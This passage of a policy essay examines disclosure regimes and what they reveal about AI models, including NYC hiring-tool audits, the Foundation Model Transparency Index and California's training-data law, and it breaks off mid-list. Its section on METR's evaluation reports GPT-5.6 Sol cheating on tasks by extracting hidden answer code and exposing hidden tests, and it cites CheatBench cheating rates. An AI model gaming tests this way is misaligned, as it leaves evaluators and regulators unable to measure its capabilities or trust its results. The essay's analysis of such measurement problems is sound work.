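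The FDA could send a warning letter, refuse an import, seize food or ask a court to stop a company's conduct, although it had to rely on companies to recall products voluntarily. It used these powers too rarely to worry most firms. In the six years to 2007 it sent 326 warning letters that cited food labelling violations, or about 54 a year. If one in ten of the 65,000 domestic firms had a faulty label, such a firm would have had less than a 1% chance of receiving a letter in a given year, even if every letter had gone to one of them. A letter was only a notice that enforcement might follow, and the FDA did not track whether companies had fully corrected their violations in good time.

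GAO's figures are old, and the FDA's practice may have improved since. The figures also don't show that most labels were wrong. A company that lies on a label runs some risk even without an inspection, because a competitor or consumer group can buy the product, have it tested and complain to the FDA. But the label looks the same to shoppers whether or not anyone has checked the numbers, so they may trust it more than they should.

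### What an AI label could borrow

A simple score is the most attractive feature to copy, but also one of the hardest. Hygiene suits a single number because inspectors can list the faults in advance and agree how many points to deduct for each. No comparable list exists for combining an AI model's usefulness to hackers, its knowledge of dangerous biology and its tendency to deceive, and a single letter grade would let a good result on one of these hide a bad result on another. Simple answers to narrow questions are easier to adapt to AI. A label could show whether an outside evaluator tested the model before release, or whether the developer applied the safeguards required by its own framework. Any cut-off would still create the temptation that produced so many scores of exactly 90 in Los Angeles. If a model above a certain capability level needs expensive safeguards, the staff who test it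 have a reason to find that it falls just short.

Restaurant hygiene grades depend on inspectors, and AI disclosures will have no equivalent unless somebody creates one. In Los Angeles, county employees arrived at times the restaurant did not choose, worked from a fixed list and could close the premises. Restaurants already answered to the county, and the grade card added publicity. An AI system card is more like a nutrition label, since the company writes it and chooses most of what goes in. Outsiders can at least test a released model, much as a laboratory can test a packet of food. A law that required a short AI label without paying for anyone to check it would repeat the FDA's problem, and a shorter label would give sceptical readers less information to judge it by.

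Like diners, AI customers choose repeatedly. People eat out often, can usually find another restaurant nearby, and see the grade in the window before they order. Chatbot users can often switch within minutes, and corporate customers can reconsider when a contract comes up for renewal. However, a diner who picks an A is protecting their own health, while most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon built with an AI model's help would never have chosen the model. Its customers therefore have much less reason to pay attention to a grade for those dangers. Consumer labels fit AI best where the buyer bears the risk, as when a company wants to know whether an assistant will leak its confidential files. For dangers that fall on everyone else, a regulator or court has to put the kind of pressure on AI companies that diners put on restaurants in Los Angeles.

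## New York City's published bias audits for hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144*, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since July 2023, and penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In theory, applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would demand fairer tools from vendors.

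### The impact ratio

The audit's central number is the impact ratio. For a tool that decides which applicants go forward, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

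US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the department's guidance confirms employers need not act on an audit's results.

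The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool finds people who can do the job, and software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The audits don't cover age or disability. Using the median can also hide a disparity in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

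Missing data can distort an audit just as much. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were 50 men and 50 women, and the tool selected 30 of the men and 10 of the women, the full rates are 80 in 150 and 55 in 150, and the ratio drops to 0.69. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), analysed all 116 audits they could find and concluded that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. They also criticised audits that pooled data in opaque ways or relied on test data.

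### What job seekers could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and applicant notices as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that had vacancies in New York City at the time, the rates were only slightly higher, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

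The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The study probably undercounts notices, because the students didn't submit applications and the law lets employers send the notice to applicants directly. This doesn't explain the shortage of audit reports, because employers have to post those on their websites.

Students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit report and often ran out of time. Employers put the reports in website footers, in careers FAQs or behind drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students identified as possible audit reports actually were audit reports. The researchers had told them to record anything plausible, so this figure somewhat exaggerates the confusion, but ordinary applicants would have had no training.

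Applicants who found a report could do little with it. Wright and colleagues were left with 13 reports after removing duplicates, and none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law doesn't require reports to explain that a lower ratio is worse. It also doesn't require any figures on human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.7 can't tell whether a person would have been fairer. Applicants may ask to be assessed another way, but employers can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, so most people can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

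Researchers did examine the audits critically, but Gerchick and colleagues had to spend hundreds of hours finding and processing them because the city keeps no central register. Some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. All three conditions depend on how the employer uses the output. Suppose two companies rent the same software. One interviews only applicants who score above 70, while the other gives the score the same weight as experience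 and references. The law covers only the first company, but applicants to both see the same online form.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. When researchers find no audit on a company's website, the company may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may be waiting for an auditor, may be withholding a bad result, or may never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

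Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, but not every screening feature meets the law's definition, so nobody can say how many of the remaining companies are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright's team, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

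Where Los Angeles required restaurants to display their grades, a missing grade was itself evidence of a violation. Wright's team proposes making missing hiring audits easier to recognize as violations by covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. California's law on frontier developers already relies partly on revenue, which outsiders can estimate more easily than how much a recruiter relies on a score. Any future rule requiring audits of those developers would need a similarly observable test.

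### Reasons to keep a bad result private

The published audits look surprisingly good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet staff at audit firms told researchers in a companion study that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and taken it down before the study began. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

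Employers have a good reason to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they do. A published ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. A single violation that continues for a year costs at most $547,500 in city penalties, and Wright's team argues that a discrimination case can cost much more, although the first federal settlement over hiring software, a 2023 age discrimination case, was for $365,000. But if an employer has only a 1% chance of having to pay, even the maximum city penalty for not publishing costs it just $5,475 on average.

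The legal risk of publishing has since shifted from federal enforcement to New York State law. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects, which impact ratios measure. In December, New York State wrote such claims expressly into its human rights law, the National Law Review reports. An applicant there can win without proving that the employer meant to discriminate, so publishing a low ratio is still legally risky.

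### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had mostly waited for complaints. State auditors tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working hotline would have missed many violations, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software has screened them.

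The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none yet proven, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The department had taken the companies' names from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

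Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council in June 2025 that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said it had received few complaints, and she promised an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Lack of expertise is only a partial excuse, because the department could have consulted the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that it neither consulted that office when judging possible violations nor used its own enforcement workbook.

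Sources disagree about how much the department could have done. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. If the Comptroller's office is right, the department could have done more and largely chose not to.

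The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the law makes such evidence very hard to obtain and the department had barely looked. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more technical help with reviews. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

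### A more aggressive department in 2026

The department changed considerably in 2026 under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the city reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, according to *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The mayor also plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. The department now has much more of the expertise Mayuga said it lacked. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the rules the department enforces, but the cases it describes concern workers' pay, not hiring software.

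Other changes could matter later. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that in October the department and two other city agencies warned companies that blaming an algorithm does not excuse breaking the law. A proposed city law, the POWER Act, would let individuals and nonprofits sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices. If it covers hiring tools, applicants would no longer depend on the department to act. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

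### What a complete register would have changed

Usable knowledge was the first of the three conditions to fail. Most applicants could not find an audit, and neither they nor the city could tell whether one was required.

Even if the city had kept a public register with a current audit, in a standard format, for every hiring tool in use, applicants would still have had no figures for human recruiters and often no other way to be assessed. The department would still have been poor at reviewing audits, since it had missed most of the problems that state auditors found in those it already had. Anyone who found an impact ratio of 0.6 in the register could not have asked the city for a penalty, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

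With a complete register, researchers and lawyers could have compared tools across employers, followed the ratios from year to year and sued over the worst results under discrimination law. But these uses give employers a reason not to publish, so a register that relied on them to submit their own audits would have had the same gaps as their websites. To fill the register, the city would have had to make a penalty for not publishing likely enough to outweigh the legal risk of publishing a bad result.

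## An index of what AI developers choose to publish

New York threatened employers with fines and still saw few hiring audits. According to an older argument in economics, fines should often be unnecessary, because people will assume that a company that stays silent has something bad to hide. If the argument held for AI developers, concern for their reputation would be enough to make them disclose. One way to test this is with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored major developers since 2023 on how much they publish.

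### Why silence should reveal bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose companies sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its product's quality and can prove it for free, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect each one to be of average quality, 50. Every company above 50 would then gain by proving its quality. Once those companies have disclosed, the silent ones all lie between 0 and 50, so buyers expect 25 from them. Now every company above 25 gains by disclosing, and buyers expect 12.5 from the rest. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

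No regulator is needed, but the assumptions are demanding. Suppose disclosure costs a company the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because rivals learn from it. Let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent between the two choices. If it discloses, it gets t − 20. If it stays silent, buyers treat it as an average silent company, which is worth t ÷ 2. So:

t − 20 = t ÷ 2, which gives t = 40

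Only companies above 40 disclose. Buyers expect 20 from companies that don't disclose and cannot tell one at 39 from one at 3. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosing, so no company discloses if the cost is 50 or more.

Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

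In the numerical example, suppose buyers think silent companies are 10 points better than they are. Even if disclosure is free, companies below 20 stay silent. With the 20-point disclosure cost, the threshold rises to 60.

A company's purchasing department may be more suspicious than a player in a laboratory game, but AI customers rarely get the feedback that made players more sceptical. Customers who assume that a silent developer trained its model on lawfully obtained data may never find out if they are wrong. VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". An index can help by printing a zero next to each question that a company has not answered.

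### How the index scores a company

A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT or Gemini, on which companies build many products. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Each indicator is worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

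For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator, and seven did. The team wrote reports on six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, 1,300 decisions in all. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

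Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score, so readers can't use the index to judge their transparency. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

The index team is an intermediary, like the groups that ranked American factories by their emissions. It gathers scattered documents into one format, which is useful because developers lay out their system cards inconsistently. Even experts miss information when they search these sources, and most customers would miss far more. The team built an AI agent to search the same public sources for the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had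 found on eight.

### Why the average fell

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Every company submitted a report |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team wrote six |

The score dropped from 58 to about 40 after the team had changed most of the criteria. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) announced the drop and mentioned that the criteria had changed. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55 new ones. Some also became harder to meet. For example, companies could previously earn a point with a vague description of what a model could do, but now had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained it for.

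The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entering the index in 2025 and averaging 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25. Companies willing to write a report may be more open anyway, but a report also lets them publish facts that no outside researcher could have found.

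Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 therefore has several possible causes. It did not submit a report, and it had switched its main model from one that anyone could download to a closed one. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to excuse, because it submitted reports in both years. It published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024 it disclosed that it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and the business software company Writer from 56 to 72, even though the indicators were harder.

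The clearest evidence of companies disclosing less comes from questions that stayed the same. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. These cases prove that some companies stopped disclosing information, but they don't show how widespread this was across the industry.

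The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. Citations to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the journal version of the 2025 paper.

### Pressure from a ranking

The best evidence that the index changed companies' conduct comes from 2024. When the team asked for reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Wan and colleagues. This accounted for much of the rise from 37 to 58 and, for three developers, about half of their points. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. The team had no comparison group, but companies probably would not have answered these particular questions at that moment if nobody had asked.

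A similar change may have happened with security. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of them. The two studies covered different companies, so the comparison is rough.

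But companies could stop cooperating whenever they liked. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. The rankings were public, but neither company had to explain its fall to anybody. In Bovens's terms, the index team can pass judgement on companies but has no power to make them answer questions.

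Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs finished at the top, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risks and so ask more questions. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy alternatives to those trained on pirated data. The pattern is close to what Grossman and Milgrom would predict when buyers are sceptical, but it is drawn from very few companies, and Amazon, which also sells its models mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

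The index may have more influence through legislators. The team behind it writes that the 2023 edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and to a bill in the US Congress. The team also discloses that one member helped write the EU's code of practice and another joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Such ties are common among people with the expertise to rate AI companies. Readers can check the scoring because the team publishes each company's report.

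### Safety and the total score

Companies earn points for publishing information, whether or not it is reassuring. A developer could publish alarming test results for a dangerous model and outscore a more careful developer that published less.

Most of the indicators are also not about safety. Ten deal directly with a model's risks and safeguards, and companies that do well on these can do badly overall:

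| Company | Total out of 100 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

Writer scored twice as high as OpenAI overall, although OpenAI published more about risks and safeguards. OpenAI lost most of its points in other areas, especially training data and computing power.

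The safety information was also weaker than these points suggest. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its safeguard tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point without supplying the information if it states that it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. The AI company Writer scored full marks on usage data, although it had said it lacked key information about how its customers used its models. The rule is fair to companies, which can't publish what they don't know, but readers may expect a company with a perfect score to have disclosed more.

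What companies publish fits the results of the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Strong capability results attract customers, while Wan and colleagues point out that risk results could help someone sue the company. Some of the others may have run no risk tests. Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that buyers know the company has the information, but buyers of AI models often don't know this.

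### Training data and the cost of disclosure

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. They earned an average of 15% of the points available in this category, and eight of the 13 earned none. Disclosing this information is unusually risky because both competitors and potential plaintiffs can use it. Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, left 27 of the 100 indicators unanswered on the grounds that the information was proprietary. Google said that revealing its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that gives such reasons is protecting a valuable secret or hiding its use of pirated books.

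California's AB 2013 should make it easier to tell them apart, although its weak enforcement is one of the gaps that Shen and colleagues identified. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, whatever the summary reveals. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

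xAI, which had scored zero for disclosing how it acquired its data, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, was too vague and took its property without compensation. In its request for an order blocking enforcement, xAI claimed that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

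Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had argued in generalities about the industry and had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors', according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

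OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which Mondaq takes as a sign that companies can comply without revealing secrets. But the summaries may simply contain too little to reveal any. OpenAI's refers to broad categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users.

The appeal depends partly on how much detail California can demand. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. California defends the law by stressing that the summaries can be general, which weakens xAI's trade secret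 claim but makes the summaries less useful to readers.

Developers also have good reason to fear some of the summaries' readers. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit newsroom behind *Mother Jones*, filed a brief supporting the law because it would help reporters do their work. It is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its journalism without permission, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. A newsroom like this has the skill to interpret a disclosure and could use it in court to hold a developer to account.

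A law can offset the legal risk of disclosing by penalizing silence. In the earlier example, where a company loses 20 points by disclosing, a 10-point penalty would lower the threshold from 40 to 20, and a 20-point penalty would make every company disclose. But California's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so a developer would need 600,000 violations to owe as much as Anthropic paid in its copyright settlement. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law, which could make a penalty more likely but would not increase it.

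## What a published evaluation result tells its reader

A developer can publish a test result in full and still leave readers unsure what it means. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, to a limited set of organisations. In an evaluation published the same day, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the model's ability at software tasks: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It warned that none was a robust measurement.

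### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as the time a skilled person would need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most of its more than a hundred tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. A simplified version of the curve is:

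p = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. METR's own curve also allows success to fall more or less steeply as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, but people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are also closer to those of a new contractor than of an employee who knows the project. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Most paid work is messier, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing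 much shorter pieces of real work than METR's chart implies. So even if the figure of 11.3 hours were reliable, it would not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol could replace an experienced engineer for a day and a half.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

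| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Rearranging the simplified curve gives:

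h = t × p ÷ (1 − p)

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10 and the horizon is 6.9 hours. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 3 in 6 and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10 and the horizon is 37 hours.

The real estimates were further apart, partly because METR had too little information about very long tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

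Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would never have solved those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. It probably would have solved some of them. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

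In the newsletter *Five Things*, mattsbiodefense (2026) found it "very unclear" which figure was correct, because nobody has set clear rules for what counts as cheating. A model that detects it is being tested might even treat finding a loophole as part of the test. METR acknowledges that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Finding a hidden answer is also a real skill, and a worrying one in a hacker, but this test wasn't designed to measure it.

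METR has published more useful estimates for other models. It put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR could use that result to support its conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, because even the top of the range was under six hours.

METR also reached a conclusion about the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol, but had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The trend is weak support for that judgment, since the question was whether this model had departed from it.

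OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a single number would have suggested

If METR had published only the figure of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked unremarkable, and a regulator would have had little reason to ask for additional safeguards. The figure is roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

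The figure of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would have caused alarm. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about 18 months. A reader might have concluded that OpenAI had suddenly moved far ahead of its competitors and that governments should intervene before the model's wider release.

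The interval around the figure of 71 hours runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. A reader given only the figure might have taken it for a sensible compromise.

These intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. With such an error, the estimate of 11.3 hours could be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same.

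Cheating will probably complicate other results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built CheatBench to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In the full title of METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

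### Three successes in ten attempts

A test without cheating can also mislead readers if it is too small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported results of 3 completions in 10 attempts and 6 in 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the second success rate is really twice the first.

A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 completions in 10, the lower limit is the rate at which a model would get three or more completions only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives these intervals:

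| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

The confidence intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 completions overlap widely. If two models both had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts each would produce a gap of three or more completions about one time in four. With 100 attempts each, rates of 30% and 60% would be strong evidence of a real difference.

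Small samples are most dangerous when a developer reports that a model failed every attempt at something harmful. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. An attacker who tried 20 times with that model would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating one task many times doesn't make up for testing too few tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A hundred attempts at one of these tasks would measure the model's success rate on that task precisely, but would be a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

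### Six details a reader needs

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, mostly about question-and-answer tests, but many of them would also suit tests of hacking or AI research. A reader of any dangerous-capability test needs at least six details:

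1. The task, and how it relates to a real danger. An example question often makes this clearer than a description does, and the developer can black out sensitive words such as the name of a virus.
2. The effort that testers put into drawing out the model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. Better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or more computing time can raise a score considerably. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard.
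3. A human baseline. A score of 40% would be alarming if virologists average 22% and much less so if they average 90%. The reader also needs to know who the people were, how many took part and whether they sat the same test.
4. The number of questions and runs, with a confidence interval.
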